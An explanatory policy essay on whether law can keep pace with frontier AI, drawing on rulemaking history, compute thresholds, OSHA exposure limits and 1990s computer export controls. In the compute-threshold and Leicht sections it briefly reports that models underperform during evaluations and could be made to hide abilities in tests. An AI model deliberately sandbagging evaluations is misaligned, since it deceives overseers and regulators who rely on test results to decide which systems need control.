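# The pacing problem and regulatory ossification in governing frontier AI

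## The objection that law cannot keep pace with AI

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Regulatory ossification is a related problem within government, in which rulemaking slows or freezes because procedures, analysis and court review make each rule hard to issue or change. Both terms predate the current wave of AI, but they now appear in the debate over whether governments should create a regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such a regulator needs a legal definition of what it regulates, a test for which models count, and rules that tell developers what to do. The objection is that all three would lag behind the technology, leaving the regulator to oversee outdated models.

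At full strength it goes like this. A legislature can only describe the technology it can see. It needs a quick way to separate the powerful models from the rest, so it picks a number, and the number stays where it was on the day of the vote. It leaves the details to an agency, which needs years to write them. By the time the rules bind anyone, the companies are building a different sort of system, the number picks out the wrong models, and the agency is starting on amendments that will arrive late as well. Meanwhile firms pay to comply with rules that no longer fit, and the public believes that somebody is watching. That argument contains three claims:

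1. Statutory definitions describe a passing technical design.
2. Compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply, stop tracking capability.
3. Rulemaking takes longer than a model generation.

Any one of these claims can be true without the others. A statute that imposes duties directly avoids the delay of rulemaking but can contain an outdated number. A statute that tells an agency to write safety standards may contain no number to become outdated, yet produce no standards for years. Slow rulemaking also does most of its harm where a rule's content depends on the state of the technology, as a list of required tests does. A duty to report serious accidents reads much the same whichever model caused the accident.

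### Where the ideas come from

David Collingridge made the oldest version of this objection in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that controlling a technology takes both knowledge of its harms and the power to change it, and that people seldom have both at once. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is part of the economy and hard to change. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes that line and treats his dilemma as, in a sense, the pacing problem restated.

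The objection conflates the slowness of lawmaking with Collingridge's dilemma. Even a legislature that could act overnight would face the dilemma, because a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are clear the technology is entrenched. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this entrenchment to politics, as groups with an interest in the technology's continuance grow up around it and obstruct control. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Adaptive regulation, which is designed from the start to gather evidence and change in response to it, descends from that advice.

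The argument about speed came later. Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert put "the pacing problem" in the subtitle of a 2011 book on emerging technologies. Marchant thought that technologies were speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down.

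American administrative lawyers had already been studying the slowdown in agency rulemaking. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, called it "ossification", and Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, made the term standard in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). McGarity argued that rulemaking now required so much procedure that it was no longer obviously better than deciding matters case by case, and that agencies were starting to look for ways around it.

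In 2026 "pacing" also came to mean deliberately slowing the development of AI. The pacing problem is a separate idea, about how fast law changes relative to the technology.

### From a US statute to a binding rule

Congress passes a statute that sets a goal and leaves the details to an agency, sometimes with a deadline. The agency then usually follows notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposed rule, and companies, advocacy groups and members of the public send in comments. The agency reads them, changes the rule where it sees reason to, and publishes the final version with an explanation. For significant rules, the White House's regulatory review office examines the text before both the proposal and the final rule are published. Opponents can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down if it finds the agency's decision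 "arbitrary and capricious".

The 1946 Act itself requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* (2013), given to a Senate subcommittee, describes the requirements that presidents, Congress and the courts have added. Agencies must answer every material comment, analyse effects on small businesses, and weigh costs against benefits for rules that may cost state governments or the private sector more than $100 million. Courts take a "hard look" at the technical reasoning. A wealthy opponent can therefore hire consultants to attack every detail of a proposal, and the agency cannot ignore any of it, because a court may send the whole rule back over one unanswered point.

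Amending a rule generally means going round again, even where the amendment is a single number.

McGarity concedes that the rulemaking process works reasonably well for routine rules, and even for many rules with large economic effects. He thinks it fails for "high stakes" rules, where the affected companies are ready to spend heavily and the agency is starting a new programme or setting an expensive precedent. The first binding federal rules for frontier AI developers would fit that description very well. Opponents of an AI regulator who cite ossification are using an argument made by people who wanted more regulation. McGarity, a past president of the Center for Progressive Reform, blamed much of the ossification on a long business campaign against regulation, and he wanted Congress to repair rulemaking so that agencies could protect people.

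### Late rules and frozen rules

Law can fall behind AI in two ways, which the objection usually treats as one. A danger can go unregulated while an agency works on its first rule, or a rule can stay in force after the reasons for it have gone because the agency cannot revise it.

A legislature can avoid a slow start by writing duties into the statute, setting deadlines, or letting the agency issue an interim final rule, which takes effect without a prior proposal and invites comments afterwards. These measures do little for a rule that has become outdated. The usual remedies for outdated rules, which do not speed up the first rule, are delegated updating (the legislature lets an agency change a number or definition in the statute), periodic review at fixed intervals, and sunset clauses, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

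Issuing rules faster can make them less likely to be revised. Interim final rules are the clearest example. McGarity told the senators that they tend to become permanent, because the agency never has to issue the final version and may hope that nobody sues. The agency can therefore issue a rule quickly, when it knows least, and leave it in place.

Sources differ on how readily agencies revise ordinary rules. McGarity testified that an agency that has been through the expense and turmoil of writing a rule has every incentive to leave it alone. But *Dynamic Rulemaking*, by Wagner, West and colleagues including McGarity, examined 462 revisions to 183 original rules at three agencies and found that agencies have various reasons to update their rules without being formally required to. Both positions can be true if agencies make many modest revisions and avoid the expensive ones. A count of revisions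 doesn't show whether an agency would reopen the one number that an entire industry is fighting over.

Nielson (2023) questions whether rules should be easy to revise. Regulators often need private investment to reach long-term goals, and companies invest more readily when they trust that the rules will last long enough for them to recover their money. Rules that are hard to change give them that trust. Applied to AI, this would suggest that a developer may hesitate to pay for better security or a testing programme if the regulator can change the requirements every few months. Nielson does not claim that ossification is always good, but his argument does mean that the fastest revision is not necessarily the best.

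### Training compute and why laws count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal points. In AI law, FLOP measures a total rather than a speed. AI laws set thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros.

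A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies three things: the number 6, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26.

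A threshold based on training compute appeals to legislatures because a developer can work out before training starts whether the law will apply, using the model's planned size and the amount of training data. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and they are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

Testing would measure a model's capabilities more directly than compute does, but it requires a trained model, and the tests are unreliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment with expert advisers from more than 30 countries, describes models that underperform during evaluations and benchmarks that fail to measure the intended skill. Regulators can check compute as a proxy for capability, but the proxy may become less accurate, notably when developers improve a model by using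 more inference compute, the computation it uses while answering.

### The case as people make it about AI

Bengio and colleagues give the most widely endorsed statement of the mismatch between the pace of AI and that of law. They write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In their view, training-compute thresholds, a current approach, may lose their effectiveness. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for proof could leave society exposed. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that the problem is weak evidence rather than early ignorance. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it supports a premise of the objection but not its conclusion.

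Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI policy, makes a sharper version of the objection in *A Moving Target*, a response to the US Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He accuses the drafters of the EU's AI Act of repeatedly writing rules around the technical design of the day. They began with rules for deployed systems, and the field moved to general-purpose models. Late in the process they added provisions on those models, including a compute threshold and duties before release, and the field moved again, to inference compute and to products that developers release and improve in stages. He adds that the leading models of 2025 would have been hard to classify under SB 1047, a 2024 California bill with its own compute threshold, if it had become law.

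Leicht doubts that regulators could see such shifts coming. Chips are general-purpose, so watching who buys them does not reveal what kind of AI they will train. Waiting for visible effects on jobs or growth is safe only if those effects build up gradually. He considers two ways round the problem:

- Rules that hold for any technical design, such as transparency duties and whistleblower protection. He supports these but thinks them too small for the problem.
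- Conditional rules, which lie dormant until AI passes some measured level. Here he expects the trigger to be either too vague to rely on or so specific that developers could game it, for instance by having a model hide its ability in a test. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that does nothing yet.

He concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, though he still opposes a moratorium, since governments may need to act quickly.

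Leicht's evidence is weaker than his argument. SB 1047 never took effect, so the claim that it would have failed is conjecture. The EU example can also support the other side. Leicht notes that a Code of Practice further adjusted the Act's obligations, which is some evidence that a law can adapt after enactment. He does show that drafters misjudged the direction of the technology more than once within a single legislative process, which supports the claim about definitions more directly than the claim about slow agencies.

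The pace of AI progress can be partly measured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks each model's "50% time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the AI can work alone. OpenAI's GPT-5, measured in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By April 2026, METR had added GPT-5.4 to its results, with three numbered versions in between, so on this evidence a model generation lasts a few months.

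The pace has also quickened. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 196 days over the whole record. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so a rule that took two years to write would apply to models with a horizon a hundred times longer than when drafting began.

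These figures overstate how much has changed for some kinds of work. A computer can mark most of METR's tasks, and models still do worse than people on tasks that need judgment; METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them good enough to use. Faisal also reports that the writer Ramez Naam used company data to calculate horizons for real workplace tasks, at 80% reliability, of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The growth rate, which is what matters for the pacing problem, is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human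 times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The growth rate itself may change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. If a legislature sets a review interval to suit today's pace, that interval could prove too long even before the first review is due.

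## Workplace exposure limits and the evidence on how slowly agencies make rules

Like compute thresholds for AI, workplace exposure limits are numbers written into law. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces several hundred "permissible exposure limits", each of which caps the amount of one chemical in workplace air, often as an average over an eight-hour shift. Most date from 1971. OSHA says on its website that many are "outdated and inadequate" for protecting workers' health, but they remain in force.

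OSHA got the limits quickly because the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave it two years to adopt existing federal and industry standards without hearings or public comment. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), a request for ideas on fixing the system, traces about 400 of the limits to a list that a private association of industrial hygienists drew up in 1968. The association updates its list every year. After the two years ran out, each change OSHA made needed notice-and-comment rulemaking, plus a hearing if anyone asked for one. By 1988 OSHA had written full standards for only 24 substances.

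### The attempt to revise hundreds of limits at once

OSHA concluded that reviewing chemicals one at a time would take decades, and that industry would introduce new ones faster than the agency could review them. In June 1988 it therefore proposed to revise the limits in bulk, using the association's current list as its guide. The final rule, issued in January 1989, covered 428 substances. It lowered 212 limits, set 164 new ones and left nearly all the others unchanged. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 683 deaths a year.

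Industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA had lumped too many chemicals together on too little evidence. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sued because it thought the method made the limits too weak. Together they contested only 23 of the 428 limits, but in July 1992 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole rule.

The judges had no objection to putting many substances in one rule. But in their opinion, which Justia publishes as *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, they held that each limit must "be able to stand independently". They reached that conclusion in steps:

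1. OSHA may regulate only significant risks. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court had read the 1970 Act to mean that OSHA must show a significant risk at the existing limit before it lowers that limit. The Court suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death would qualify.
2. The new limit must remove or reduce that risk as far as is feasible, so OSHA has to estimate the exposure at which the risk stops being significant.
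3. A limit is feasible if the technology to meet it exists or is within reach, and if the cost will not threaten the industry's survival. OSHA has to show both for each affected industry.
4. OSHA needs "substantial evidence" for all of this, which is a stricter test than the "arbitrary and capricious" one that most agencies face.

Each of these findings concerns a particular chemical, and some concern that chemical in a particular industry. If OSHA had written 428 separate rules, it would have needed a full set of findings for each. The judges found nothing in the Act that excused OSHA from making those findings when it combined the rules.

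OSHA estimated the deaths and illnesses that the whole rule would prevent, but for most individual chemicals it summarised some studies and then announced a limit. The limit for bismuth telluride seemed to rest on one study, which had found almost no effects in animals at several times the permitted concentration.

OSHA's cost analysis had the same weakness. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, OSHA compared the dry cleaners' costs with the sales and profits of the entire "personal services" sector, which includes funeral homes and barbers. It did not examine industrial degreasing, the solvent's other main use. The industry said it could not meet even OSHA's new limit of 25 parts per million, while the union thought 10 might be feasible. The judges could not tell from the record who was right.

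The judges accepted that a bulk revision might have been "the only practical way" to update the limits, but told OSHA to ask Congress for permission. An AFL-CIO official told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect, but the outcome was extreme and unfortunate". She thought the judges should have upheld the limits that nobody disputed.

### What the ruling did to the cost of updating

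OSHA tried again on a smaller scale in 1995. It identified 60 priority substances and cut the list to 20 and then to seven. It spent several years on risk assessments and site visits for those seven but never proposed a rule. OSHA explains that worker exposure to some of the chemicals had fallen sharply, industry had voluntarily reduced exposure to others to safe levels, and the rest would have needed much more analysis. When OSHA (2014) asked the public for ideas, 95% of its exposure limits had not changed since 1971.

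This is strong evidence that a number in a rule can remain unchanged even when the agency, many employers and the unions all want it updated. It is weaker evidence that this is inevitable, because much of the difficulty came from the findings that the 1970 Act requires. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, Congress itself listed 187 hazardous air pollutants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can set technology-based standards for their sources without first proving that each pollutant is dangerous. The EPA must review those standards at least every eight years. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, contrasts this with OSHA's law, which requires no periodic review.

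### How long OSHA's standards take

GAO examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010, measuring the time from OSHA's first public sign of work on each standard to the final rule. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months, with individual standards taking from 15 months to 19 years. More than half of the average time passed before OSHA published a proposal.

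The 1989 revision of the exposure limits took 15 months, the fastest of the 58 rules. OSHA saved time by leaving out the analysis that the court later demanded.

GAO did not find that rulemaking had steadily slowed. Standards took 70 months on average in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. Officials and outside experts gave the auditors three main explanations for the long times:

- **Added procedure.** Consulting small businesses through a formal panel adds about eight months. If OSHA wants to survey an industry, designing the survey and getting White House approval takes at least a year.
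- **Changing priorities.** The head of OSHA typically stays about three years, and a new one tends to bring new priorities. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 full-time staff on a single rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries, compared with the usual five, and other standards stalled. Congress then cancelled the rule.
- **Demanding court review.** OSHA has to research every industrial process that uses a hazardous substance. It usually relies on employers to let its researchers in.

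These explanations come from interviews, so they show what insiders believed rather than how many months each cause added. According to Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, GAO's witness at a Senate hearing acknowledged that nobody had documented why the scaffolding standard took 19 years.

The average also leaves out unfinished standards. OSHA had been working on a silica standard since 1997 and still had no final rule when GAO reported. But OSHA is slow even for an American regulator. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that the auditors found its process took about 50% longer than the EPA's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's.

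Old rules can also hinder better practice. Many OSHA standards cite outdated versions of industry standards, so an employer who follows the current version may be breaking the law. GAO reports that this may discourage some employers from updating their equipment or methods. An AI rule that named a particular test could likewise discourage a developer from using a better one.

### Hard look review and the retreat to recalls

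Most agencies face the "arbitrary and capricious" test, which judges can also make demanding. In the early 1970s the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. developed "hard look" review, in which judges expect an agency to explain its decision in detail, justify any change from its earlier position and consider the alternatives.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) is the usual authority for this approach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had cancelled a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court held the cancellation arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Agencies must therefore give good reasons for removing a rule as well as for making one, so a regulator that thinks its AI threshold is obsolete cannot drop it without justifying the decision.

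Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst studied how court review had affected the same agency and found that it had retreated from writing safety rules for future cars and come to rely almost entirely on recalls of cars already on the road. By their count, which Yackee and Yackee (2012) cite in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, the agency lost six of twelve court cases about its rules but only one about a recall. A recall needs evidence about one defect in one car model, which is easier to defend than a prediction about a whole industry. But a recall comes after the product is in use, so an AI regulator that made the same retreat would be acting on AI models that the public already had.

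Twelve cases are a small basis for a theory of regulation, and agencies often recover from defeat in court. William Jordan, a law professor, followed 61 rules that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. The agencies saved at least part of their policy in all but five cases, often by explaining the same rule better. OSHA's defeat over its exposure limits was unusually bad because the court rejected the agency's method as well as its explanation.

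### The evidence that most rules are quick

Until about 2010, the argument for ossification rested mainly on case studies like these. Jason Webb Yackee, a law professor, and Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, tested it on large samples. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010) used data from all active federal rule-writing agencies between 1983 and 2006 to test whether proposals that had to go through extra steps, such as White House review, took longer to become final. Those proposals did not take significantly longer. The extra steps may even have sped rules up, though that effect could fade or reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time.

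That study had no data from before the supposed slowdown, so the Yackees built a second dataset from the Federal Register. It covered every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990, on matters from endangered species to mining. They matched each proposal to its final rule by hand. They reasoned that if rulemaking had ossified in the mid-1970s, Interior should afterwards have issued fewer rules, taken longer over them, abandoned more proposals and relied more on informal guidance.

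Yackee and Yackee found little sign of a serious or widespread problem. Interior issued 2,718 final rules in the period, most within a year of the proposal and the vast majority within two. The average time was only slightly longer after 1975 than before. They acknowledge that some rules get stuck, and name OSHA's rule on repetitive strain as a likely example, but argue that scholars had mistaken the worst cases for typical ones.

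Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had tested the wrong claim. Richard Pierce, another law professor who had long argued that rulemaking was ossified, admitted that he and others had described the problem too broadly. Like McGarity, he confined it to high-stakes rules, which correspond roughly to the hundred or so "economically significant" rules that the government issues each year. Averaging these with thousands of minor rules hides the cases that matter most.

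Pierce also objected to measuring the time a rule takes from its proposal. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution had found an average of four years of work before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Applying that ratio to Interior's rules, he suggested that most of them had taken six to eight years in total. That extrapolation is weak, because a change to hunting rules on federal land probably needs far less preparation than a limit on factory emissions. But his general point that much of the work comes before the proposal fits GAO's figures for OSHA.

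Counts of proposals also omit rules that an agency never proposes, so OSHA's years of work on seven chemicals would not appear in a dataset like the Yackees'.

Pierce seems right that the economically significant rules are the ones that matter, and the Yackees seem right that little had been measured. Pierce conceded that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of such rules. GAO's review of 58 standards helps fill that gap, but it covers only OSHA, which works under an unusually demanding law.

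### The faster routes

Nine of the 58 standards in GAO's sample had a timetable set by Congress or a court, and they took about 55 months on average, roughly half as long as the others. The timetables may not explain the whole difference, since Congress may prefer to set them where the need is obvious, and for at least three of the nine it also waived some procedure. In one case it ordered OSHA to make specified changes to its rule on blood-borne diseases within six months, without the usual steps. OSHA met the deadline, helped by work it had already done. Officials at the Mine Safety and Health Administration warned GAO that a deadline for one rule can lead the agency to put off others.

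The Administrative Procedure Act also lets an agency issue a rule without first proposing it if the agency has "good cause" to find that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must publish its reasons, and a court can reject them. Agencies often use this exception to issue interim final rules. Comments are plainly unnecessary when an agency corrects a typing error, but they would not be unnecessary for a new AI threshold that imposed duties on another company, so the agency would have to show that it could not wait for them.

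OSHA may issue an emergency temporary standard immediately if workers face "grave danger", but must replace it with a permanent one within six months. OSHA used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down five of the standards at least in part. In the last of these cases, OSHA estimated that a lower asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths over the six months, but the court found the projection too uncertain. OSHA had not used the power again by the time of GAO's report.

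The mine safety agency has a similar power and had issued five emergency standards since 1987, and no one challenged any of them. It regulates a single industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year and faces the more lenient standard of court review. A regulator for a handful of frontier AI developers would resemble the mine safety agency more than OSHA, as long as Congress did not give it OSHA's burden of proof.

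AI could speed up some of the work of rulemaking. McGarity thought the slowest part might be assembling the record and writing the explanations that accompany a rule, and language models are well suited to sorting comments and drafting text. But AI cannot make an employer open its factory to researchers or stop a new administration from changing priorities. Companies can also use AI to write longer objections, which would add to the agency's work.

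In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit rejected limits that OSHA had supported with the same stock sentence for one chemical after another. An agency that let a model write 428 plausible explanations without checking the evidence behind each could lose in the same way, because fluent text can hide a missing finding.

### Changing one number or writing a whole standard

Changing one number is not necessarily easier than writing a safety standard, because the difficulty depends much more on what the agency must prove under the statute than on the length of the amendment. In its 1989 rule, OSHA changed only the exposure limits and left out duties to monitor the air or examine workers, but each limit still needed its own findings on risk and feasibility.

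Congress could make an AI threshold easy to change by requiring the agency to make only one finding, such as that the new number better separates the most capable models from the rest. The agency could support that finding with data on training runs and test results. If the statute instead made the agency prove that models just below the current threshold pose a significant risk, the agency would face the same problem as OSHA. Such evidence is scarce for AI, and developers would have strong reasons to dispute it.

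The change would be controversial even if the finding were simple. Newly covered companies may sue if the threshold is lowered, and groups that want stricter rules may sue if it is raised, much as the AFL-CIO sued OSHA. Even without strong opposition, Interior's record suggests that preparing a proposal and then spending a year or two turning it into a final rule would take several model generations.

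A full safety standard, with required tests and security measures, would be more like OSHA's ordinary work. A standard begun today would be finished in 2034 at OSHA's average pace, or in 2031 at the pace of OSHA standards that had deadlines.

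## Export limits on fast computers, from the 1990s to 2006

While OSHA struggled to revise its exposure limits, the US Commerce Department raised its speed limit for computer exports seven times between 1993 and January 2002. American companies needed a licence to sell computers faster than the limit to certain countries, and chip makers kept producing ordinary computers that came close to it. This is probably the closest precedent for a compute threshold, because officials had to keep raising a number that stood for computing power.

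In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1 countries, close allies such as Japan and most of Western Europe, could buy computers of any speed without a licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea and much of Latin America, had a fairly high limit. Tier 3, the subject of most of the later argument, had lower limits and covered about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

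### Speed as a stand-in for military use

Officials wanted to control how buyers used the computers, but speed was much easier to check. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had matched speeds to military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists some of these uses, from antisubmarine sensors at lower speeds to the effect of blasts on underground structures at higher ones.

A computer's speed was only loosely related to its military usefulness. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, point out that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. Simulating a nuclear explosion also takes data from real tests, which few countries have. In 1999 the White House told Congress that no speed was low enough to rule out significant military uses. People run their programs on the fastest machine they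 can afford, so the machines they use reflect their budgets as much as their needs.

The Commerce Department began measuring computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, in 1991. Manufacturers calculated the rating from a computer's design, without running any program. They worked out how many operations per second each processor could perform in theory, counting operations on short numbers as well as long ones, and then combined the figures for all the processors.

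A chip's rating in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) depended almost entirely on its clock rate. By the manufacturers' estimates, Motorola's G4 chip scored 2,469 MTOPS at 400 megahertz and 4,630 at 750, or 6.17 per megahertz at both speeds. Extra processors counted for slightly less than the first, so eight of Intel's Pentium III Xeon chips scored 8,983, seven times the 1,283 of a single chip. The rating left out how fast a processor could fetch data from memory, which often determines how fast a real program runs.

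### How the limit moved

The table gives the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3. The first two figures predate the tiers. Military buyers had a lower limit, initially 2,000 MTOPS, until the government merged the two limits in 2000.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Ordinary computers near the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | Few; fast computers were mostly stand-alone machines |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Still few |
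| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 7,000 | Multiprocessor workstations; officials expected machines of 7,000 to be widely available within two years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Eight-processor Pentium servers at 8,983, with 12,251 expected by July 2000; a single G4 chip at 2,469 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Machines using mass-market chips due within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor machines at 26,000, expected in early 2001 |
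| January 2001 | 85,000 | Most new desktops at 2,000 to 6,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor servers, forecast for early 2002 |

A government can update a numerical limit often, though the US government did not keep to its first timetable. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, set limits meant to last 18 to 24 months, but the next increase came three and a half years later. In July 1999 the White House promised a review every six months, and the limits rose four more times by January 2002.

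The bureau could move this fast partly because it skipped notice and comment, which the Administrative Procedure Act does not require for rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function". The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) appeared as a final rule eight days after the President reported the change to Congress. A domestic regulator of AI safety could not count on that exemption.

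Apple used the export limits in its advertising in 1999. According to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, Steve Jobs said that the US government classed the new Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it to more than 50 nations. The restrictions described in government documents were milder. At 2,469 MTOPS, the 400-megahertz chip was over the 2,000 limit for military buyers in Tier 3 but far below the limit for civilians. Apple could sell the desktop computer to a civilian in China or India unless an agency objected, but a rule meant for supercomputers required it to notify Commerce first.

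For civilian buyers, the limit stayed well ahead of desktop machines. In October 1999 it was about five times the rating of the fastest single chip on sale:

12,300 ÷ 2,469 ≈ 5.0

In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip scored between 3,000 and 4,000, so the new limit was seven to nine times higher:

28,000 ÷ 4,000 = 7.0 and 28,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 9.3

By 2001 the limit was at least 14 times the speed of most new desktops. It rose faster than chip speeds because officials based it on the largest multiprocessor machine they thought they could not control. That machine had eight processors in 1999 and 32 in the forecast used for the 2002 increase. Once officials began updating the limit regularly, it rose ahead of the market, whereas the usual objection to thresholds is that they fall behind the technology.

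### The report to Congress and the wait

After the 1996 change, exporters shipped fast computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to GAO (1998). In November 1997 Congress took back some control through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998.

Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reprints the relevant part, section 1211, as later amended. An exporter had to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy, State or the arms control agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but first had to send Congress a report that covered:

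- how far other countries could already supply computers between the old level and the new one;
- all the military uses of computers at the new level;
- the effect of those uses on US national security.

The new level then took effect after 180 days, and Congress did not have to vote on it. Congress could object during that time but could block the change only by passing another law.

The six-month wait applied only to the notification level, so the White House could raise the licence limit for civilian buyers immediately. It did so in 1999, but the notification level stayed at 2,000 until 23 January 2000. Six months was a long time in this market. When the President reported the next change to Congress on 30 August 2000, the fastest mass-market chip scored at most 4,000, and manufacturers expected one scoring 6,100 that autumn. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions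 to License Exception CTP* (2000), the new notification level could not take effect until 26 February 2001.

In October 2000 Congress cut the waiting period for later reports to 60 days. It still required the reports to answer the three questions, which the White House had been answering badly.

### Rises without a security analysis

GAO reviewed the President's reports and found the same gap each time. The 1999 report described foreign supply and military uses but did not assess how those uses would affect US security. Instead, it discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry. It also justified the new limit by calling computers below it "widely available" and "uncontrollable", without defining either term. Defense officials told GAO that manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor machines in the millions, but an industry study their department used forecast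 sales of under 200,000 eight-processor machines in 2000.

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 military uses that the government's own study had found at or below the new limit. Forty-seven of the 172 lay between the old civilian limit and the new one.

The 2002 increase in the limit had the weakest support. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The White House told Congress that ten named companies would make 32-processor servers widely available by early 2002. The auditors contacted all ten, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one, Unisys, was making such a server that May. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or market for it. Defense officials acknowledged that the level was "driven by the market" and by what the administration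 thought it could control. Computers at or below the new limit met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

The agencies argued that if a buyer can get a machine anyway, a licence requirement loses American companies sales and protects nobody, however powerful the machine. They also argued that the US military depended on a strong domestic computer industry. GAO showed that nobody had checked whether raising the limit harmed national security, though it did not show that any particular rise had done so. But a limit set this way now marked the speed at which officials had given up trying to control computers, rather than the speed at which a computer became dangerous, and officials relied on sellers to tell them which computers they could no longer control.

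### Clusters of ordinary machines

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many slower computers into a cluster. By 1999 engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the White House set in August 2000. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost. Each machine was slow enough to export freely, and the GAO report of 2000 concluded that controls on individual machines were therefore ineffective.

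That verdict may be a little too strong. Clusters are harder to run than to build, and some problems cannot be split into parts that separate machines can work on at once. Two years later GAO itself objected that the higher limit would let countries buy ready-made machines that they had struggled to assemble. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The controls probably still made some military work slower and less reliable, even though they could not stop countries from getting the computing power.

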